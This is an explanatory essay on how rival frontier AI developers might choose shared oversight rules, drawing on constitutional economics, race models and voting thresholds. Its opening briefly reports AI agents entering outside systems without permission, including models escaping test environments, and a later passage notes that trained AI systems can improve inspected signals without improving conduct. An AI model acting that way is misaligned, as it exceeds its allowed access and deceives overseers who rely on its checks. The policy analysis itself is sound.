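# How to choose rules for overseeing competing AI developers

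## What does it mean to choose rules for rival AI developers?

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these models to write text and software, and increasingly let them work as agents, which are programs that pursue a task across the internet or a company's computers with little supervision. Developers, the companies that train the models, compete for customers, investors and staff, and each gains by releasing a stronger model before its rivals do.

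A developer's mistakes can harm other people. An OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

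An oversight rule is a requirement on how developers build, test, release or report on their models, with some way of checking that they comply. Before anyone can write such a rule, someone has to decide who must agree to it, how exact it should be, and how it may change as people learn more about the risks. Constitutional economics studies how groups choose the rules they will live under. It was developed to study voters and governments, but much of its reasoning also applies to companies.

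### Developers and oversight

Rule-makers first have to decide which companies the rules cover. Anthropic proposed a policy framework in June 2026 that would cover a company only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The Australian government, which announced planned legislation in November 2026, referred to the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge and gave no threshold. A company can easily check whether its revenue exceeds $500 million, but it may have to argue about whether its model is at the cutting edge.

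Oversight usually combines several activities, one of which is testing. The developer or an outside evaluator gives a model tasks and records, for example, whether it can break into a protected computer or supply a missing step in making a biological weapon. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes an assessment that the British Standards Institution (BSI) offers for finished applications such as chatbots. BSI assesses the finished application because a customer's own data, instructions and safeguards change how the underlying model behaves.

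Reporting covers published safety plans, public reports on new models and notices to a government when something goes wrong. Anthropic followed its framework with a draft federal bill that would give outside evaluators 72 hours to tell the US Department of Commerce about certain listed kinds of imminent danger. Auditors examine the company more than the model, checking whether the controls it claims to have exist and work. Auditors can need checking too, so the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 layers an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee on top of the controls.

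A release condition states what must be true before a developer may release a model, or what would justify stopping the model. Anthropic's draft would let the government order a halt only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Department of Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge. Sanctions are the penalties a developer faces for breaking a rule, such as a fine, the loss of a certificate or exclusion from a market.

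### Who can make the rules

A company can write rules for itself without its rivals' consent and change them whenever it likes, but the rules don't bind those rivals, who never agreed to them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, prefers this arrangement. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and that Meta believes each developer should be responsible for its own products.

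Several companies can also make rules jointly. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes a plan to set standards for testing before release, incident reports and the certification of auditors, though the body's enforcement powers are still undecided. Its membership is also undecided. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the founders do not expect to include Meta and many developers of openly published models in the first round of evaluations, and that some people in the industry fear the body will create a new barrier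 to entry and shut certain competitors out of writing the standards.

A standards body such as BSI is more independent of the companies. One of its schemes assesses how a firm manages a product's risks, using a framework from the US standards institute NIST and an international standard. Developers don't have to apply. Such standards gain force when a buyer, an insurer or a law requires them, as EU law does for some high-risk systems.

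A state can compel and punish, at least within its own territory. Australia plans a regulator, with the power to impose penalties, for any company that wants to offer the most advanced models there. Several states can also act together, with or without companies. Six countries and ten AI companies backed a joint declaration in Paris in November 2026, though BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The signatories argue in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

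These rule-makers can interfere with one another. Anthropic's bill, for example, would override some US state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

### Seven developers

Suppose seven hypothetical developers, A to G, compete and need common rules for releasing new models. A currently leads, with a model about six months ahead of B's. Their shares of the group's total computing power give a rough measure of size: A has 30 per cent, B and C have 20 each, D and E have 10 each, and F and G have 5 each. The order could change if G finds a better training method next year or A wastes a year on a poor one.

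Members of the public use the models and bear part of the harm if one goes wrong, but they are not among the seven developers and have no vote on the rules unless the rules give them one. An introduction on Econlib to public choice, the economic study of politics, uses an example from David Hume to explain why this is usual. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project fails if he shirks, but a thousand neighbours will hardly manage it. The seven developers are closer to the two neighbours, because they are few, deal with each other repeatedly and can watch what the others do. Millions of users cannot easily assemble, follow the details of a test or bargain over them, and each has little reason to try because one voice changes nothing.

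So a bargain that suits all seven developers can still be bad for everybody else. The rules might give the public a say through a representative with a vote, a regulator with the power to refuse a release, or a duty to publish test results so that outsiders can object before a model is released.

### Three levels of decision

Suppose D releases a new model. The release is an act. D was free to release the model because it had passed a test required by a rule of conduct. Under that rule, which the seven had agreed on, an outside evaluator must test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before release. Some months later, D, E, F and G decide that the test is too easy and propose a harder one, which would fall mainly on the largest models. Their proposal is subject to a rule for making rules, which requires five of the seven to agree before the test can change.

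The approval threshold is the number or share of parties that must agree. Here it is five and the proposal has four votes, so the old test stays. Under a simple majority, the same four votes would have changed it. If the seven developers had instead weighted votes by computing power and required 70 per cent, A, B and C could have changed the test against the wishes of the other four, perhaps to one that F and G could not afford. Econlib's introduction makes the general point that the same people with the same goals may reach dramatically different outcomes under different systems of rules.

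Choosing rules means deciding how later decisions will be made. A developer is choosing rules when it argues for a threshold of five, and acting under them when it votes on a harder test the following spring. These call for different arguments. A developer that says the test is too strict is objecting to a decision made under the rules, and it can still fully accept the procedure that produced the test. If it says that four companies should not be able to impose a test on the other three, it is objecting to the procedure, and that objection would stand even if the test were a good one.

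Rules for making rules also need to be more stable than the rules of conduct beneath them. A developer planning a long and costly training run can live with a test that changes now and then by a known procedure, but it cannot plan if the procedure itself is open to renegotiation every month. Econlib's introduction recommends more caution in changing such rules because they shape all the later bargaining, but it says they deserve "a presumption, not worship", so they remain open to criticism.

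Somebody had to choose the threshold of five by some procedure, and somebody had to choose that procedure. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, a founding work of constitutional economics, call this an infinite regress. They resolve it by assuming that everyone must agree at the last stage, which they call constitutional. They do not claim that actual constitutions came about this way. They use unanimity as a standard, by which a change in the rules is an improvement if all the parties would accept it. In the example, all seven developers sign a founding agreement that lets any five of them change the test later.

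### Why rivals may agree on procedure

A developer might sign an agreement under which five others can outvote it because, as Buchanan and Tullock argue, people weigh a rule over all the decisions it will govern. A person may accept a rule that will sometimes work against him if he expects to gain more from it than he loses. Requiring everyone's consent to each decision would protect him completely, but he would have to share the time and effort needed to obtain it.

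This explains why a developer might want some common procedure. Agreement on a particular one requires a further argument, which Buchanan and Tullock give in their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. A person choosing a procedure does not know on which later issues he will be in the winning coalition and on which in the losing one. He therefore cannot pick the procedure that favours his side, and his own interest leads him towards one that serves an average participant well. Later writers named this condition the veil of uncertainty. Buchanan and Tullock compare it to players discussing the rules of a game before they play. None of them knows which rule will help him in a particular round, so they can talk about what would make a good game.

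B and E disagree about whether the test should also cover biology. B sells to drug companies and would bear most of the expense. Each knows exactly where its interest lies, and discussion may not change either's position. Their interests are less clear when they choose how many votes it should take to change any test over the next ten years, because the next proposal may burden B, E or neither. Both have reason to reject a threshold so low that a few rivals can impose expenses on them, or so high that a single rival can hold out for favours. They may still differ over the right number, but Buchanan and Tullock regard such differences as conflicts of opinion about how a rule would work, which people can narrow by analysis and discussion.

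The argument assumes neither generosity nor selfishness, and Buchanan and Tullock maintain that replacing "individual" with "group" throughout would not change the results much, which helps when the parties are companies. The argument does assume that nobody can profitably rig the procedure. To do so, a developer would have to foresee which issues will arise and how an impartial procedure would settle them. It would also have to know of another procedure that served it better on those issues, by enough to outweigh its losses on everything else, and get the other developers to agree to it. Buchanan and Tullock concede that a person may often have the foresight, so they rely on the difficulty of coming out ahead overall and, above all, on the need for everyone's agreement.

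They also say the reasoning breaks down when a group holds power and knows it is dominant, because its members then have no economic reason to grant the others an equal say. Some mobility between groups is enough to fix this, because coalitions then tend not to last. Developer A is the difficult case among the seven, because the more confident it is of keeping its lead, the less reason it has to accept one vote in seven.

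### Three difficulties

The decision cost of a rule is the time, effort and delay involved in reaching agreement, and it grows as more parties have to agree. Delay also adds a cost of inaction, which is the harm that continues while no rule is in place. If the seven developers take eight months (an illustrative figure) to agree on their first test, they release every model in those months without it, and outsiders who took no part in the talks bear some of the consequences.

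Nobody can say with much confidence how likely the next model is to help an attacker or disobey its developer, or how much harm would result. Past incidents give limited guidance on the worst cases. Baker Botts observes that those disclosed by leading developers by November 2026 included no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. The models also change between one rule and the next, which is why the Paris signatories want evaluation methods that keep pace with them.

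Those subject to the rules also learn from experience. An inspector usually sees a compliance signal, such as a test score, a report or a total of computing power used, rather than the conduct itself. A developer that knows which signals she checks can improve them without improving its conduct. Learned behaviour is conduct shaped by past rewards or penalties. It can arise in a company, whose staff notice which reports bring trouble, and in an AI system, because developers train their models by rewarding some outputs and penalising others.

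## Why can each developer not set its own rules?

A developer that writes its own safety rules bears the full burden of following them, while its rivals stay free to move faster. Suppose that A and B, two of the seven developers, must each decide whether to build their next model carefully, with tests and safeguards that take time, or fast, without them. The table shows what each developer earns, in illustrative units, after any losses it suffers itself.

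| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 6 by being careful and 8 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 3 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 3 when both could have had 6. A can't fix this by adopting a stricter rule for itself, because if B stays fast, A drops from 3 to 1. Nor can A rely on a promise from B, since B gains 2 by breaking it. A rule that binds both, with a penalty large enough to cancel that gain, would give each of them 6.

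The table leaves out harm to the public. Suppose that when both developers move fast, they also do 10 units of damage to outsiders. Racing then leaves the developers 6 units worse off in total and everyone else 10 units worse off, but the developers have a commercial reason to care only about their own 6.

Now suppose that speed is harmless and that two fast developers earn 7 each instead of 3. Going fast is still the better choice for each developer whatever the other does, but now it also leads to the best joint result. A rule requiring care would cut each developer's earnings from 7 to 6. Both developers go fast whether or not speed is harmful, so their conduct alone can't show whether a common rule would help. The rule-maker has to know how much harm the speed does, and to whom. If fast developers earn 7 each while outsiders lose 10, both developers will oppose a rule that the public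 needs.

### Teams, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

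A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning, which is worth more to it the greater its enmity. It also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The two effects balance when the safety level equals the maximum capability divided by enmity times the number of teams, or 1 if that is lower. The other two cases, in which teams know their own capability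 or everyone's, have longer formulas. With a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk here. More surprisingly, information about capability can raise it too. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its closest rival is just behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to full safety, so the leader is more cautious when its lead is larger.

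There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low. More fundamentally, each team in the model chooses only once, so it cannot respond to what its rivals do.

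### What newer models add

The 2013 model leaves out budgets, although a developer cannot use the same staff and computing power for speed and safety at once. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes dividing resources between the two each firm's central choice. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.) In its model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account by the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic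 Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, each of which undervalues waiting because it fears moving second.

The same account gives a reason developers might ask for regulation while investing billions in speed. A constraint that applies to all of them frees each one from the pressure to keep up, so a firm can want one out of self-interest.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster developers race than a common rule would allow. In the model, three developers each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. They race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that finishes earlier has a better chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future earnings of all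 three. When the developers compete, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint earnings, they take 69 months, and the probability is 6 per cent.

Each of the three developers would delay less under its own rule than under a common one, for two reasons. First, it counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the rest falls on its two rivals, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. Second, it gains by taking the prize from a rival, which does nothing for the three as a group. A racing developer therefore accepts another month's delay only if the month cuts the accumulated hazard by at least 8.3 per cent, whereas 0.25 per cent is enough under the common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those 8.3 percentage points.

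The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that the race would match them. If the starting probability is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a much smaller absolute reduction. The benefit also depends on safety research making progress during the delay. If it made none, slowing down would only lengthen the time people live with dangerous AI models, and in Gan's model even a common rule would then not slow development.

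Gan considers what happens if one of three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule while the other two remain unbound. The two rivals reduce their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. By Gan's formula for the contest, the restrained developer's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1 per cent.

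The models differ on how rivals respond to restraint. According to the account of their work, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small step back by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving developer earns anyway, and by speeding up if it is smaller.

Developers can also watch each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Only racing is stable if the danger is low, and only pacing is stable if it is high enough. Under pacing, the leader pauses purely for profit to let safety knowledge catch up.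 At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist, so much depends on what each firm expects of the other. A common rule might help there simply by giving both firms reason to expect restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a long lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals raises the risk, but they model a single round, in which the leader can use that knowledge only to judge how close it is to losing. Over many rounds, a firm can also use it to respond when a rival sprints, which makes sprinting less attractive. Developers release models repeatedly, so the model with many rounds is more realistic, and its result is a reason to require developers to disclose what their unreleased models can do.

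### When a common rule does harm

The Anh Han, a researcher at Teesside University, and his co-authors have built a series of models that includes a counterpart to the case of harmless speed, in which a rule lowered each developer's payoff by 1. The models use evolutionary game theory, in which simulated teams copy whichever strategies have earned the most. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), 100 teams race in pairs. A safe team takes precautions, which lower its payoff, and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Every round brings a small benefit, and the end of the race brings a large prize.

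In a short race the prize matters most. Two unsafe teams finish *s* times sooner than two safe ones, so the prize is worth *s* times as much per round, but each team loses its winnings with probability *p*. When *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, teams are better off if all of them are safe. They may still be unsafe, because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and other teams copy it. Safety spreads by itself only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

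If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, the risk is enough to make teams work safely without a rule. Between 33 and 78 per cent, all teams would gain from working safely but drift into unsafe work, so a rule helps. Below 33 per cent, the teams as a group do better by taking the risk, so a rule that stops them leaves the group worse off.

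The expected length of the race changes the answer. In a long race, the steady earnings from each round outweigh the prize, so a team loses more from a setback. At a setback probability of 60 per cent, unsafe teams take over in a short race, while safe teams do better in a long one. Teams in a long race can even take fewer risks than would be good for them as a group. Two rule-makers who agree on how dangerous a technology is may therefore need opposite policies if one expects the race to end in two years and the other in twenty.

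Strict enforcement can also go too far. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when safe teams can slow down unsafe ones by giving up some of their own speed. Sufficiently strong punishment makes safe development prevail where the teams need it, but it also holds back innovation where the risk was worth taking. Rewarding safe teams with extra speed avoids this problem in several of the cases the paper examines. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) reports another solution, in which teams may choose whether to join a binding safety agreement and only those that join and then break it face sanctions.

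These results are a fair warning against regulating every fast-moving technology, but they understate the case for rules on the most capable models. Han and colleagues count only the teams' welfare. They find the same thresholds when a setback also hurts the other racers, but they leave out harm to people outside the race. Including it would lower the 33 per cent threshold and widen the range in which a rule helps. Han also concedes that the data needed to estimate risk and gain are usually missing early in a technology's development, when the rule-maker has to decide.

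### Evidence from conduct

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of people into a race of this kind. In each round, each participant chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or drew, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

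The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants didn't choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They chose somewhat more safely when they were ahead, though this result is fragile and loses statistical significance in one version of the analysis. The participants were also individuals playing for small stakes, without boards, engineers or customers. Still, the strongest finding, that people mostly reacted to what their rival did, fits the payoff table.

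Anthropic sets its own rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

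A careful A facing a fast B would reason the same way. Gan cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the objection that a developer which slows its research may lose commercial leadership to a rival. If the rival then reaches the same capability anyway, the company has lost its position and the public has gained little from the pause. A company far ahead can pause and keep its place, which explains the exception for a significant lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety level also rises with its lead.

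*The end of voluntary pauses*, the title of a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, sums up the critical view of the change. A pledge that lapses when a rival is close offers no protection in a close race, when the temptation to skip safeguards is greatest. Unless somebody outside the company decides what counts as a significant lead, the exception may never apply. By dropping the pledge, Anthropic also gave up whatever influence it had on other developers, which was useful if Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are right that credible restraint slows rivals. But their argument requires a commitment that rivals believe, and the change showed that a policy a company can rewrite alone is a weak commitment.

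The episode is limited evidence for the theory. The payoff table predicts that a lone pledge will not last, and Anthropic's did not. But the table cannot explain why Anthropic made the pledge at all, and a company may change its policy for several reasons at once, including a changed view of the risks. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down fits the table better, because a developer that prefers a payoff of 6 to a payoff of 3, but cannot get the 6 by acting alone, has good reason to ask for a rule that also binds its rivals.

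### When rivalry rewards care

All of this assumes that speed wins customers. Some customers may prefer a careful developer, particularly a bank or hospital that would suffer if a model leaked its records. Suppose these customers can tell which of A and B is careful and move their business to it, so that a careful developer facing a fast one earns 7 and the fast one earns 2. Two careful developers still earn 6 each, and two fast ones 3 each. Each developer now earns more by being careful, whether the other is careful (6 against 2) or fast (7 against 3), so both will be careful without a common rule. Meta's view that each developer should answer for its own products is strongest in a market like this one. Gan's model cannot test that view because the developers' payoffs do not include income from customers.

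The argument depends on what customers can see and what they pay for. They see only signals of compliance, such as a certificate or a published test result, and they can compare two developers only if both publish results of the same tests. Getting developers to do this may require a common rule, though a much lighter one than a limit on speed. Customers also pay mainly to protect themselves. A firm that uses a model to write software loses nothing when the same model helps a stranger attack a power station, so it has little reason to pay extra for a developer that prevents this. Competition for customers will therefore probably do more to make products reliable than to prevent harm to third parties.

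Competition can also make developers too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a model now or test it first and release it later. The first to release gains market share, but its experience in the market also shows its rival whether the technology is safe. When the risk that a model is unsafe is fairly low, the firms may release too early. At a higher risk, each may wait for the other to release first, and fewer models reach the market than would maximise their joint profit. At a still higher risk, neither firm releases early, nor would they if they were run jointly. A rule that delays release helps in the first case, makes the second worse and has no effect in the third.

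A common rule also affects who can compete. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A test that costs all seven developers the same amount is a minor expense for A but could be a serious one for F and G, the two smallest. A may therefore support the test partly because it is expensive.

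## How many parties should have to agree to a rule?

A high approval threshold would give developers F and G some protection against tests they cannot afford. If six of the seven developers must agree to a new test, F and G can block it together, but if four are enough, A, B, C and D can impose it on them. However, a high threshold also protects other minorities, including one that wants to continue a dangerous practice, and it slows agreement.

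### Weighing two costs

Buchanan and Tullock model this trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. Suppose developer B is choosing a threshold for all the group's later decisions about tests, without knowing which decisions will go against it. The threshold is *k*, the number of the *n* parties that must agree before a decision passes. B expects two kinds of cost, and both depend on *k*.

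The external cost, E(*k*), is what B expects to lose from decisions that others make without its consent. It is highest when *k* is 1, because any single developer could then impose a test on the other six. Buchanan and Tullock compare this to a town where any resident can order repairs to his own street and charge them to all the taxpayers. Each resident gets the whole benefit and pays a small part of the bill, so the town spends too much on roads. As *k* rises, fewer decisions go against B. When *k* equals *n*, nothing can pass without B's consent, so the external cost is zero.

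The decision cost, D(*k*), rises with *k*. The total is

C(*k*) = E(*k*) + D(*k*)

and the best threshold for B is the one with the lowest total. B should keep raising the threshold for as long as one more required vote saves more in external cost than it adds in decision cost.

For the seven developers, we use the illustrative functions E(*k*) = 100(1 − *k*/7)² and D(*k*) = *k*². The last column of the table adds 3*k* for the harm from inaction, assuming that each further required vote delays the rule.

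| Developers that must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total with cost of inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.7 | 9 | 41.7 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 18.4 | 16 | 34.4 | 46.4 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 25 | 33.2 | 48.2 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 36 | 38.0 | 56.0 |
| 7 | 0 | 49 | 49.0 | 70.0 |

If we ignore the cost of inaction, the best rule requires five of the seven parties to agree. Raising the threshold from four to five cuts the external cost by 10.2 and adds 9 to the decision cost, a net gain of 1.2. Raising it from five to six cuts the external cost by only 6.1 and adds 11 to the decision cost. Including the cost of inaction lowers the best threshold to four.

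Five beats four by so little that any cost of inaction above 1.2 per required vote makes four the better threshold. The answer also depends on how much it hurts to be outvoted. If it hurts twice as much, so that 200 replaces 100 in the formula, the best threshold without a cost of inaction is six. Unanimity becomes best only when that number passes 637. Nobody has measured these costs for AI developers, and Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, doubts that external and decision costs can be added on a single scale. The model is therefore not enough to justify choosing five. It is more useful for finding out why two people disagree about a threshold. One may fear hostile decisions more, expect harder bargaining, or think that the wait for a rule will do more damage.

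Buchanan and Tullock also compare the total with the cost of making no collective decisions. Suppose a race without common rules costs B 40. Common rules then leave B better off if the threshold is four, five or six, but worse off if it is three, which costs B 41.7, or unanimity, which costs B 49. A developer can therefore support common rules under one threshold and oppose them under another without contradicting itself.

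A group also has reason to use different thresholds for different decisions. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people want near-unanimity for decisions that could take away established rights. Their example is a zoning board, which may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners before it changes the permitted use of a plot. An order to withdraw a model already on sale could ruin its developer, so the seven might require six votes for it, but only four to change the format of test reports. Rules that apply to everyone alike also lower the external cost, which makes a lower threshold acceptable. F has less to fear from four rivals if they can only impose tests that they must also take, though the same test may still cost F a larger share of its budget.

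### Why a simple majority is a natural stopping point

Neither cost curve in Buchanan and Tullock's model bends at one half, and they see little reason to prefer a threshold of 51 per cent to one of 49. With a threshold below half, however, contradictory proposals can both pass. If three votes are enough, A, B and C can require developers to publish their test results, and D, E and F can forbid it.

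This matters only when the two decisions can't both take effect. Rae gives the example of the US Supreme Court, which agrees to review a case if four of its nine justices want to. Four votes can be enough because accepting one case doesn't stop the Court from accepting another. The seven developers could let any three of them commission an extra investigation. Emergencies can justify an even lower number. Tarko (2021) points out in *Self-Governance, Robust Political Economy, and the Reform of Public Administration* that one person is enough to raise a fire alarm, since nearly everyone agrees on what to do about a fire.

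Rae also offers a positive reason for a simple majority. A committee member is disappointed when a proposal it favours fails or one it opposes passes. Rae assumes that each member is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, whatever the others think. If both disappointments count the same, a simple majority makes them as rare as possible. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proved this result, now known as the Rae-Taylor theorem. On these assumptions, each of the seven developers would be disappointed in 34 per cent of votes with a threshold of four, 38 per cent with a threshold of three or five, and 49 per cent with unanimity.

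A committee of seven developers illustrates the reason. Thresholds of four and five give different results only when exactly four members favour a proposal. Passing it then disappoints three members, and rejecting it disappoints four. The same comparison works when the two mistakes are not equally harmful. Suppose that acting against a member's wishes harms that member *w* times as much as failing to act when it wanted action. When *k* members are in favour, rejecting the proposal does *k* units of harm and passing it does (7 − *k*)*w*, so it should pass only if *k* is the larger number. The best threshold is five if *w* is 2, six if *w* is 3, and unanimity if *w* is above 6. If failing to act is the more harmful mistake and *w* is one half, the best threshold falls to three, and two contradictory proposals could again both pass.

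So the threshold could depend on the direction of the change. A group that thinks wrongly relaxing a safety test is three times as bad as wrongly keeping it should require six votes to relax it. When danger is urgent, failing to act can do great harm, so the threshold should be low. Rousseau, whom Rae quotes, thought a majority of one should be enough when a decision must be made instantly. But if it takes four votes to tighten a test and six to relax it, any two developers can keep a useless test in place. A and B may want to do that because the test burdens F and G.

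That example violates the theorem's assumption that developers make up their minds independently. If A, B, C and D always vote together, they win every vote under a simple majority, and the other three lose whenever they disagree with the bloc. Rae also deliberately leaves out how strongly members feel, so a test that takes A a week of work counts as much as one that forces G to close. A higher threshold gives the minority some protection in both cases, but it also protects minorities whose objections are weak.

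### Parties that demand a price

The decision cost in the table rises smoothly, by 13 between six votes and seven. Buchanan and Tullock expect a much sharper rise near unanimity. When the threshold is low and one party asks too much for its vote, the others can turn to someone else. If F refuses to agree, there are 15 ways to find four votes among the other six developers, six ways to find five, and only one way to find six. If all seven must agree, the others cannot pass the rule without F.

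Suppose a new test would benefit each of the seven by 10 units. Under unanimity, F can refuse to vote for it unless the others hand over part of their combined gain of 60. If F and G each demand 30, the other five would have to give up 60 for a test that brings them only 50. The proposal fails, although it would have benefited all seven. Buchanan and Tullock note that unanimity rewards whoever is most stubborn and seems least reasonable, so even a developer that wants the test has reason to pretend otherwise.

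A hold-out may ask for an exemption or a later deadline instead of money. Its objection may also be honest. If the test really would force F to close, F's refusal is what the high threshold was meant to allow. The other developers can't easily tell an honest objection from a bargaining position, and a lower threshold that makes holding out less profitable also makes honest objections less effective.

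In the 1990s, the major trading powers got past hold-outs in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) by withdrawing from it and entering a new treaty that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Reluctant countries could join on the new terms or lose the benefits they had under the old ones. Five developers could try the same with F and G if membership brought something valuable, such as a certificate that customers insist on. If membership mainly restricted them, F and G would be happy to stay outside and move fast while the other five were careful.

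A low threshold also loses much of its value if nobody can make the outvoted parties comply. In the model of *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, no outside authority can force a country to follow a collective decision, and unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions. Seven developers with a voluntary agreement are in much the same position. They might vote four to three to require a costly test, and then only the four who voted for it might apply it. If a state enforces the rules with penalties, the other three have to comply, and the argument for a low threshold is much stronger.

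### Developers of unequal size

Equal votes suit F and G better than they suit A, which has 30 per cent of the group's computing power and may prefer to stay out. States have long faced this problem. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, survey the main voting systems and conclude that all of them are controversial and unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this less to the behaviour of powerful states than to the intellectual difficulty of designing a system that lets a group decide efficiently and also protects its members' legitimate interests.

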